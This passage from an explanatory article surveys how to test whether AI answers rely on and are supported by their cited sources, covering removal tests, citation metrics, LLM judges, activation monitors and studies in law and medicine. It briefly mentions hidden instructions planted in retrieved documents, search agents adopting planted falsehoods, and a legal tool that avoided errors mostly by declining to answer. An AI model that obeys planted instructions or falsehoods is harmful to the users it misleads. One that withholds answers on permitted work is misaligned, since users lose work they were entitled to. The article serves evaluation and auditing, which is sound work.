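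The tests require the saved passages, the same model version and control over what goes into the prompt. A chatbot that runs its own searches usually doesn't offer that control, but a developer who builds a RAG system has it.

One run before and one run after isn't enough, as the unstable answers from Command R+ show. *The Deterministic Horizon* defines a score for removal:

score = P(claim | passage present) − P(claim | passage removed)

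An auditor can estimate both probabilities by repeating the question. If the claim appears in 19 of 20 runs with the press release and in 6 of 20 without it, the score is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. With so few runs, the margin of error is about 0.2 either way, so a score of 0.65 shows a clear effect, but a score of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

For a search agent, removing one document can also change every later search. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, had a small agent answer 1,000 questions from HotpotQA. They deleted each document it had read, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the run. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first found a passage that named her as Linda Lingle, then used her name to search for her party. The final answer depended on the first passage, even though that passage didn't mention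 a party.

For 35.7% of the documents, removal made the run worse even though the document on its own didn't help a model answer the question. With a different measure of a document's usefulness on its own, the figure was 27.2%. "Worse" means a less accurate answer, a less productive next search or extra turns, so removal didn't always change the answer. Still, an agent's citations may leave out documents that determined where it searched.

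Reading the agent's written reasoning is quicker than any of these tests. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge whether agents' reasoning made proper use of what they had just retrieved. On HotpotQA, two well-known agents, Search-R1 and ReSearch, did so in only 56% and 59% of cases. Reasoning that ignores a document is a warning sign, but a mention of the document doesn't prove that it affected the answer, because the model generated the reasoning too.

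### Many random removals

Removing one passage at a time becomes slow when the input is long. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many sentences at once, at random, and work out afterwards which ones mattered. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the input into parts, usually sentences, and delete a random selection of them.
2. Calculate the probability that the model would still write the original statement, word for word. Call it p.
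3. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value and so suits a linear model better than a probability does.
4. Repeat with other random selections, then fit a linear model that gives each part a weight. A large positive weight means that the part made the statement more likely.

The fitting procedure, called LASSO, pushes small weights to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for an input of 98 sentences. Removing each sentence separately would have taken 98 runs.

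Suppose three passages go into the prompt: the press release with the refund, a news article that gives only the value of the contract, and an unrelated blog post. With invented probabilities, four random selections might give:

| Passages left in | Probability of "A$97,587" | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, news article | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| Press release, blog post | 0.88 | 2.0 |
| News article, blog post | 0.12 | −2.0 |
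| Blog post | 0.05 | −2.9 |

The last two rows differ only in the news article, so its weight is −2.0 − (−2.9) = 0.9. The second and fourth rows differ only in the press release, so its weight is 2.0 − (−2.9) = 4.9. The first row then gives a starting value of 2.9 − 4.9 − 0.9 = −2.9, which leaves the blog post with a weight of zero. A weight of 4.9 means including the press release multiplies the odds of the statement by about 134. The starting value corresponds to a probability of about 5% with no passages, which is what the model's memory contributes. Real data don't fit a line this neatly, so the method uses more runs and the fit is approximate.

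Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 removals, it consistently matched or beat the alternatives. One alternative, adding up the model's attention weights (which indicate how strongly each token draws on earlier ones), worked nearly as well for Llama but poorly for Phi-3.

The method can also find influences that the answer doesn't cite. In tests where a document contained a hidden instruction to the model, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential part of the input over 95% of the time. The main practical obstacle is that the auditor needs the probability the model assigns to a given text, which not every commercial service provides.

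### How redundant passages hide reliance

Suppose the prompt includes both the press release and the transcript of the Senate hearing, and both give the refund. Again with invented numbers:

| Passages left in | Probability of "A$97,587" |
|---|---|
| Press release and transcript | 0.97 |
| Press release only | 0.95 |
| Transcript only | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Removing either document alone lowers the probability by 0.02, so an auditor who removes one at a time will conclude that neither mattered. Removing both lowers it by 0.92. Random removals handle this case better because some of them leave out both documents. A linear model fitted to the four rows gives each document a weight of about 3.2, which correctly marks both as influential but misjudges their combined effect.

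Random removals can also fail when there are many copies. If six news sites reprint the same agency story and each has a 50% chance of deletion, all six disappear in only one run out of 64 on average, and 32 runs have a 60% chance of never removing them all. An auditor can avoid this by grouping the passages that state the same fact and removing the whole group.

The model's memory acts as another copy that nobody can delete. If an auditor removes every document about Germany and asks for its capital, the model will still answer "Berlin". This shows that the model can answer without the documents, but not that it didn't use them when they were available. For well-known facts, removal tests therefore can't distinguish a faithful citation from a post-rationalised one.

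### When reliance matters to the reader

A reader who has the passage open may not need to know how the model arrived at the claim. If a government page says that Deloitte repaid A$97,587, that page is a good source for the figure, whether the model read it there or remembered it. Scholars often recall a fact and then look up a reference for it. Wallat and colleagues argue that a model should omit the citation when it answers from memory, or name its memory as the source. Omitting the citation would be more honest about where the claim came from, but the reader would lose the page needed to check it.

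Whether the model relied on its sources matters more for the claims that nobody checks. Suppose a report has 60 citations and a reviewer checks ten. If the reviewer picks them at random, the share that pass is a fair estimate for the rest, however the model produced them. But a reviewer who picks prominent or familiar claims is checking those the model is most likely to get right from memory. On obscure points the model's memory is worse, and a citation chosen by matching names or phrases is more likely to be a bad one. A good result on familiar claims is better evidence about the obscure ones if the model takes both from its documents.

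Relying more on retrieved text isn't always better. The search agents in RAG-Stress relied on it so heavily that they often adopted planted falsehoods. Relying on it too little does the most harm when the documents are right and the model's memory is wrong. Suppose a tax threshold changed last month, and the search returns the new regulation along with four older guides. A model that answers from memory gives the old threshold and can cite any of the four guides to support it. A reader who checks the cited guide finds the old figure there and accepts the answer.

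Checking the cited passage can't reveal this error, because the evidence against the claim is in a document the answer doesn't cite. An auditor with the full list of retrieved documents can look for newer ones that contradict the answer. The auditor can then remove the four guides and ask again to test whether the model uses the newer documents at all. If the model still gives the old threshold when the new regulation is the only document provided, its answers on recent law need checking against the law itself.

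## How to test whether sources support claims

Checking whether sources support an answer is easier than testing whether the model relied on them. It takes only the finished answer and the cited documents, so any reader can do it. There are four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Restore the context that each claim needs to make sense on its own.
3. Fetch the passage that the answer cites for the claim, and read the text around it.
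4. Decide whether the passage supports the claim, supports part of it, doesn't support it or contradicts it.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Most versions of this procedure derive from a standard called "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS). Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) set it out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A claim meets the standard if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to the statement "According to P, s", where P is the cited passage and s is the claim.

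In their main example, a user asks how old George Harrison of the Beatles was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that sentence by itself. Adding his name doesn't help much, because "George Harrison was 25 years old" was true for only a year. The claim to check is that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Some claims also need a date, such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which became true only in late 2016.

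Restoring context also helps with the wrong-drug errors described earlier, because the drug named in the question becomes part of the claim.

Splitting an answer into claims to check can drop a qualifier, as splitting a document can. If "the department says that no recommendation changed" becomes "no recommendation changed", the checker will test a stronger statement than the one in the answer.

Suppose the cited passage gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and says that his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968. The four verdicts would look like this:

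| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out. | Supported | The dates imply it |
| Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out, and it sold well. | Partly supported | The passage has nothing on sales |
| Harrison recorded the album in India. | Unsupported | The passage has nothing on where he recorded it |
| Harrison's first solo album came out in 1970. | Contradicted | The passage gives 1968 |

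The first verdict requires subtraction, which AIS allows. It also allows addition, but this can depend on what the reader already knows. In another of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, a passage gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions, which the passage states only for the first. Two careful people could disagree about this claim. The researchers report moderate to high agreement among trained annotators.

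AIS doesn't measure whether a claim is true or how good its source is, so those need separate checks. An unsupported claim may well be true. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that many detection methods wrongly label correct statements as hallucinations because the retrieved text doesn't mention them. A reviewer should treat "unsupported" as a reason to look for another source. "Contradicted" is more serious because either the source or the answer must be wrong.

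### Citation recall and precision

Turning verdicts into a score requires rules for sentences with several citations or none. The most common rules come from a benchmark called ALCE, by Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. It treats each sentence as one statement:

citation recall = (sentences that their cited passages, read together, fully support) / (all sentences)

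citation precision = (citations that pass) / (all citations)

In ALCE, a citation passes if its sentence is fully supported and the citation isn't "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it.

Suppose a system has four passages about the Deloitte report, simplified here:

- **A:** "Deloitte refunded A$97,587."
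- **B:** "The contract for Deloitte's report was worth A$440,000."
- **C:** "Deloitte's report cited academic papers that do not exist."
- **D:** "A spokesman would not say whether the department blamed AI for the errors."

The system then writes a five-sentence answer:

| Sentence | Citations | Fully supported? | Citations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's report cited papers that do not exist. | C, A | Yes | 1 of 2 |
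| Deloitte refunded about 22% of the contract's value. | A, B | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| The contract was worth A$440,000. | B | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The department blamed AI for the errors. | D | No | 0 of 1 |
| No recommendation changed. | None | No | – |

Citation recall is 3/5, or 60%, and citation precision is 4/6, or 67%. In the first sentence, A fails the precision test because C supports the sentence without it. The second sentence needs both of its cited passages for support, so both pass. The department does say that no recommendation changed, but the fifth sentence still lowers recall because the answer gives the reader nowhere to check it.

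ALCE uses software to decide whether passages support a sentence. Its judgments matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Precision is harder to judge partly because of a known gap in ALCE's rule. If one citation supports a whole sentence and another supports half of it, ALCE counts the second as irrelevant, though a human reader would probably find it useful.

Citation recall on the benchmark also depends heavily on how citations are attached. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT reached 73.6% recall when it wrote with the passages in its prompt. When it answered from memory, and software then attached the most similar passage to each sentence, recall was 26.7%, although the answers contained nearly as many of the correct facts. The model dates from early 2023, so the gap may be different for newer models.

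In another test, Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic recall score. On a sample, the automatic score rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, but the score from human assessors rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%. About half of the apparent improvement came from choosing answers that the checker overrated. A developer who uses a checker to select or train a system needs a different measure, preferably human assessment, to report how good the system is.

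### What an average hides

A citation recall of 95% sounds high. But if each claim has an independent 95% chance of support, the chance that a 20-claim answer has no unsupported claim is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Chance that each claim is supported | 20 claims, all supported | 60 claims, all supported |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 5% |
| 99% | 82% | 55% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 74% |

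Errors within an answer are often related, because one bad search can spoil several claims. Suppose 100 answers contain 20 claims each, and sources support 95% of the claims, leaving 100 unsupported. About 64 answers would contain at least one unsupported claim if the errors were independent, but only 20 would if the errors came in groups of five, each in a different answer. The average support rate is the same in both cases, so a developer should also report the share of answers in which every claim is supported.

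An average also gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong dose lowers the score as much as a wrong page number. A system can raise its score by adding sentences that are easy to support. An answer that copies the top search result and cites it gets a nearly perfect ALCE citation score, so Gao and colleagues also measure fluency and correctness.

### Entailment models and LLM judges

Checking hundreds of answers by hand is slow, so developers use two kinds of software. An entailment model, or natural language inference (NLI) model, takes a passage and a claim. It returns either a yes-or-no answer or the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. These models are usually small and need little computing power. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted with instructions, the claim, the evidence and often the question. It can return a label, a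 score or an explanation.

Some errors are common enough for a reviewer to look out for:

- **Numbers.** The claim may require a calculation that the passage doesn't spell out, as in the Harrison and *Lord of the Rings* examples. A checker can reject a correct sum or accept a wrong one made of familiar figures. Recalculating numbers separately is safer.
- **Partial support.** A yes-or-no checker has to put a half-supported sentence on one side or the other. Splitting the sentence into smaller claims helps.
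- **Long documents.** Many checkers cut off text beyond a fixed length, so they may never receive the relevant paragraph.
- **Evidence in several passages.** Each passage fails alone, as with the 22% refund. The checker has to receive all the cited passages together.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that adding human-labelled examples of hallucinations to an LLM judge's instructions substantially improved its evaluations. The work comes from Vectara, a company with a commercial interest in RAG.

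### No checker wins on every kind of answer

In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested whether a checker that scores well on one set of answers also scores well on another, which matters to developers choosing a checker by its published score. They ran eight automatic checkers on 1,610 pairs of a claim and its cited evidence, drawn from four datasets in which people had already labelled whether the evidence supported the claim.

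Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a checker scores a randomly chosen supported claim higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. A perfect checker gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. The table gives scores for a general NLI model, BERTScore (which measures how closely the words of two texts match in meaning), MiniCheck (a model trained to check claims against documents) and Claude Opus 4.8 as an LLM judge.

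| Dataset | Average length of evidence | NLI model | BERTScore | MiniCheck | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 103 words | 0.904 | 0.692 | 0.884 | 0.918 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 82 words | 0.822 | 0.838 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| ExpertQA | 174 words | 0.565 | 0.569 | 0.577 | 0.731 |
| LFQA | 321 words | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.852 | 0.878 |

The NLI model was the best of the eight automatic checkers on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but barely better than guessing on LFQA, which has long answers. BERTScore did the opposite. It measures how closely a sentence resembles the evidence, not whether the evidence supports it, so it probably did well on LFQA because the unsupported sentences there also resembled the evidence least.

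Truncation of long evidence doesn't explain the NLI model's failure, since doubling the model's limit from 256 to 512 tokens left its LFQA score at 0.527. The model scored 0.800, the best of the eight, on HAGRID, a separate dataset with long answers but short quoted evidence. That fits the idea that the model struggles to combine many sentences of evidence, though Ding and colleagues say they can't separate this explanation from other differences between the datasets.

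They also simulated a developer's choice by picking the checker with the best average on three datasets and using it on the fourth. On average, its AUROC was 0.172 lower than that of the best checker for the fourth dataset. Always using MiniCheck reduced the gap to 0.044, but a developer would have needed labels from all four datasets to know that MiniCheck was the safe choice. In a second test on eight other datasets, four different checkers each came first on at least one.

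The LLM judge avoided the worst failures but cost about 100 times as much. Its figures come from samples of 120 pairs per dataset, and 15% of those pairs produced no usable score. The set-up also limited the judge to 1,500 characters of evidence. A 321-word passage has roughly 1,900 characters, so the limit probably cut off the end of many LFQA passages.

Adding a second LLM judge is a limited safeguard, because two models can agree and both be wrong. On 160 pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.83) but only moderately with the human labels (about 0.47).

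### Reading the model's activations

Some monitors examine a model's activations instead of its text. LatentAudit (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) averages the activations for the answer's most distinctive words into one vector. It then measures the distance between that vector and one representing the retrieved text, giving more weight to directions in which examples normally vary little. The monitor flags the answer if the distance exceeds a threshold, which the developer sets using about 200 labelled examples.

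On medical questions with Llama-3-8B, LatentAudit reached an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.948 for GPT-4o as a judge. LatentAudit took 0.77 milliseconds per answer and GPT-4o took about five seconds, so LatentAudit is fast enough to run on everything a system writes.

Partial support was again the hardest case. With Qwen-2.5 on HotpotQA, the monitor separated supported answers from contradicted ones with an AUROC of 0.986, but from partly supported ones with only 0.836. The researchers also created the bad examples themselves, for instance by swapping in contradictory evidence, and natural errors may be subtler. One printed example lists a correct rejection as a false positive, which raises doubts about how they counted errors. In it, the monitor rejects a claim that a therapy reduces mortality when the evidence shows only that the therapy had been evaluated in 100 patients.

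The method can't directly audit closed models, and the researchers tested it only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It gives one score for the whole answer, so a reviewer still has to find the bad claim. If the retrieved text is false, an answer that follows it passes.

### Human assessors against an LLM judge

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises, compares LLM judges with trained people on answers from real RAG systems. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results. Teams submitted answers of up to 400 words to broad requests for information, citing sources for each sentence. NIST assessors and the open model GPT-OSS 120B then judged whether the cited sources supported the answers to 17 of the requests.

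Both gave each sentence 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted precision divides the total points by the number of cited passages judged, and weighted recall divides them by the number of sentences. The scale has no separate grade for contradiction.

To save time, they judged only the first passage that each sentence cited. In the five-sentence Deloitte answer, the sentence about 22% would get half a point, because passage A gives the refund but not the contract's value. The answer would score 2.5/4, or 63%, for precision and 2.5/5, or 50%, for recall. Under ALCE's rules, it scored 67% and 60%. Two reasonable sets of rules can therefore produce different support rates for the same answer.

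The model and the assessors ranked the systems in broadly the same order, and Upadhyay and colleagues call GPT-OSS 120B a reliable substitute for people when ranking systems. But its scores were much higher. For all 38 runs (submitted sets of answers) with the highest weighted recall from the assessors, the model gave a higher weighted precision than people did. The gap averaged 14 percentage points and ranged from 4 to 31. One run built on GPT-5 got 41% from the assessors and 68% from the model. Individual rankings also changed, and the run with the 31-point gap rose from 17th to 6th. An LLM judge like this one can help a developer compare two very different systems, but its support rate shouldn't be reported as if people had measured it.

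Human labels contain errors too. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compares GPT-4o with human assessors on 45 submissions and 36 topics from 2024. They disagreed mainly about partial support. Some assessors had marked sentences as unsupported because they hadn't read the passage carefully. Another person who judged the disputed cases afresh agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessor. Strict or hurried assessors, as well as a lenient model, may therefore have contributed to the 14-point gap in 2025.

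### Correcting a judge's count

If an organisation knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the total. Two rates describe the errors of a judge that flags unsupported claims. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsupported claims that it flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes. The flags come from both groups:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

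Here the true rate is the share of claims that are really unsupported. Solving for it gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

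Suppose a judge flags 20% of claims, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The estimated share of unsupported claims is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10/0.70, or 14.3%. Out of 1,000 claims, about 143 are unsupported. The judge flags 114 of them and misses 29, and it also flags 86 supported claims. The formula corrects the total but doesn't show which 86 flags are wrong, so somebody still has to read the flagged claims.

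The result depends heavily on the two error rates. If the specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.90, the estimate would be 20%, and at 0.85 it would be 7.7%. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, the denominator is 0.20, and a one-point change in the flagged rate moves the estimate by five points.

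To measure the judge's error rates, people have to label a random sample of claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. The claims should come from the same kind of answers that the judge checks, with enough unsupported claims to estimate sensitivity and enough supported ones to estimate specificity. Labelling only the claims that the judge flagged won't work, because it leaves out the unsupported claims that the judge missed.

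The usual approximation for the variance of the estimate shows how large the sample must be:

variance ≈ [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + r² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here f is the flagged rate among n judged claims, r is the estimated true rate, se is sensitivity and sp is specificity. The labelled sample contains m₀ supported and m₁ unsupported claims. With 1,000 judged claims and a separate random sample of 200 labelled claims (about 171 supported and 29 unsupported), the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 630 labelled claims.

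But you can estimate the share of unsupported claims from those 200 labels without a judge, with a margin of error of only about 5 points. If the labelled sample comes from the answers being audited, this human count is more precise than the judge's corrected estimate.

A method called PPI++ uses both. It starts from the human count and adjusts it:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in the sample)

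The weight given to the judge, λ, is chosen to reduce the variance. In this example, the best value is about 0.45, which lowers the margin to about 4 points.

The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when an organisation measures its judge once and then applies the result to many systems. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, this works only if the judge's error rates stay the same across systems. Ding and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt that the rates stay the same when the type of answer changes. A team that measured its judge on short factual answers should label a new sample before applying the correction to long legal memos.

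## How cited AI answers perform in law, medicine and research

How much retrieval improves an answer seems to depend largely on what the model already knows. In DeclineCraft, one search nearly tripled accuracy, probably because models had memorised few details of Minecraft. On legal questions, two leading research tools with retrieval gave false or wrongly sourced answers 17% and 33% of the time, compared with 43% for a general chatbot without retrieval. On medical questions, one assistant did slightly worse with retrieved guidelines than without them.

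These figures come from tests that used the same questions for systems with and without retrieval. Studies that only check citations can't measure the difference retrieval makes, because they have no answers produced without it for comparison.

### Legal research tools against a chatbot

Legal publishers once advertised retrieval as a way to eliminate nearly all hallucinations. LexisNexis promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested such claims with 202 questions about US law. The researchers registered the questions in advance so they couldn't later pick the ones that made the tools look bad.

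Between March and May 2024 they put every question to Lexis+ AI, to two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and to GPT-4 without any documents. Some were bar exam practice questions, others had answers that depended on the court or the date, and 22 contained a false premise. One of those 22 asked for a case showing that a pedestrian could face theft charges for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

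The researchers graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support a key statement. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, or answered correctly without a source. Another grader, working only from the written criteria, agreed with the original grades on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
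|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | at least 17% | at least 45% |

GPT-4 hallucinated in 43% of cases, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), which takes the figure from the paper's chart. Lexis+ AI's rate was therefore 26 percentage points lower and Westlaw's 10 points lower. With 202 questions, the margin of error on a 10-point gap is about 9 points, so Westlaw's advantage is much less certain than Lexis+ AI's.

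The last column, calculated from the other three, shows that Ask Practical Law AI avoided errors mostly by not answering. Magesh and colleagues likewise found that when the two Thomson Reuters products responded, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

The systems differed in more than retrieval. The publishers disclosed little about how their tools worked. The researchers also told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have led it to give wrong answers where it would otherwise have declined. Westlaw's tool offers the closest comparison because it also appeared to use GPT-4, and it showed the smaller gain.

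Length matters too, because a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's with the same error rate per word, about 26% of them would have contained a hallucination. The difference in length would therefore account for roughly half the gap between the two products.

Many of the errors involved real cases. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made it a crime to sleep on state-owned land without permission, and cited *Byrd v. State*, the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error.

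LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the study behind these rates appears to describe older versions of the products and calls for caution in using it today.

### A midwifery assistant that did better from memory

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. It searches 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents and gives the top three to Gemma 4 E4B, a model with 4 billion parameters.

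One test used 312 primary-care cases from Kenya, written by nurses. For each case, doctors listed the key facts a good answer should contain, and an LLM judge measured what share of them the assistant gave. The assistant gave 32.8% without retrieval and 27.9% with it. About 16% of its answers were potentially harmful either way.

Retrieval hurt the larger model more on HealthBench, a set of health questions with marking criteria written by doctors. Answers gain credit for content they should include and lose credit for content they shouldn't, up to a maximum score of 1. Retrieval lowered the score by 0.01 for the 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.10 for one with 33 billion. The second loss is substantial, since models of about that size scored roughly 0.26 without retrieval. Ren's explanation is that a large model already stores most of the medical knowledge, so the passages add little and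 may interfere with its answer.

On the Kenyan cases, with an earlier prompt, a new search model raised the share of relevant passages from 27% to 40%, but the share of key facts stayed at about 12.5%. Ren concludes that the search is "essentially solved" and that the problem is how the small model uses what it receives. That overstates how well the search works, since about 60% of the passages still weren't relevant and the average passage scored only 2.13 out of 6 for relevance. The result may mostly show that three mediocre passages don't help the model.

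On individual questions, the assistant's answers were clearly better when it retrieved the right passage. When asked about a pregnant patient with "severe nausea", it retrieved a section on treatment and named several drugs. When asked about the same patient with "hyperemesis gravidarum", the clinical term for severe nausea and vomiting in pregnancy, it retrieved a definition and a student exercise, then recommended "an antiemetic" without naming one.

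Ideally, the software would use retrieval only where it helps. Ren tried this with another small model on 300 questions. A perfect choice for each question would have raised the share of key facts from 29.7% to 35.4%, but the search scores were no better than chance at predicting which questions would benefit.

Ren keeps retrieval anyway, for three reasons. A nurse-midwife can check a claim against the cited guideline page. The documents may contain a local protocol or dose that the model never learned. Ren also argues that a model working from sources is less likely to invent things. The first two are good reasons to accept a small loss in average quality. The test doesn't support the third, since the rate of harmful answers hardly changed. All these scores come from LLM judges, and neither clinicians nor nurse-midwives have tested the system in practice.

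### Quotations that cover only part of a claim

If retrieval is mainly meant to let readers check the answer, the citations have to support it. In *VERICITE*, Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) had four models answer 500 biomedical questions using abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. They then used an entailment model to check whether each citation supported its sentence. With three or five abstracts per question, only 27% to 41% of the citations passed this check. The share fell when the models received more abstracts, up to 15.

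Ma and colleagues also gave the models the documents that the question set marks as correct. The answers improved, unlike those of the midwifery assistant after its search upgrade, but the citations supported them only slightly better. So much of the problem was how the models cited. The entailment model may also have contributed, since Ding and colleagues found that such checkers can do badly on long evidence.

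An earlier audit, SourceCheckup (2025), used an LLM judge to check the web sources that a model cited for medical questions. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sources failed to fully support at least half of the responses.

For their own test, Zhang and colleagues used fourteen models, including some of the newest, such as Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They gave each model the same sections from four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and asked 222 questions that a language model had written from those guidelines. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program checked the wording of the quotations, and an LLM judge assessed whether the quotations alone established the whole claim.

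| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims fully supported after a search of the same guideline sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

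Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately but often too little. In one answer, it wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks. The quotation covered the aspirin and the dose but not when to start.

For the last column, the judge looked for the missing evidence in the sections the model had received. The evidence it found raised Claude Opus 5 from 37.1% to 85.1% and cut its gap to GPT-5.4 from 38.5 percentage points to 7.6. Most of the added details were therefore in the guidelines. Across all fourteen models, the quotations contradicted only 2 of about 7,000 claims.

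A doctor who reads only the quotations can confirm about a third of Claude Opus 5's claims, and one who has time to read the whole section can confirm most of them. When Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt to require quotations for every point in a sentence, support improved for most models.

The conditions were favourable because the researchers chose questions that the guidelines could answer. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, also searched for missing evidence and was one of the models tested. On 70 cases it agreed closely with two human annotators, who also co-wrote the paper. Checks with two other judges found no sign that it favoured its own answers.

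### Research reports with working links

The models in Zhang and colleagues' test worked from four guidelines, but a research agent has to find its own sources on the web. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the reports that fourteen models wrote as research agents. The queries came from two existing benchmarks and required information from several sources.

A program extracted every link and matched it with the sentences it appeared to support. The first of three tests checked whether the link opened. In the other two, an LLM judge decided whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

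| Model | Queries that produced a cited report | Links that worked | Relevant pages | Fact check passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
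| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

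For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of claims passed the fact check. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

The three open models (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B) mostly failed at an earlier stage, producing a cited report for only 17% to 40% of queries.

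### What counts as a failed fact check

Onweller and colleagues call the last measure "factual accuracy", but it measures support, so a true claim can fail. A claim also fails if the judge is uncertain. Several other choices affect the rates:

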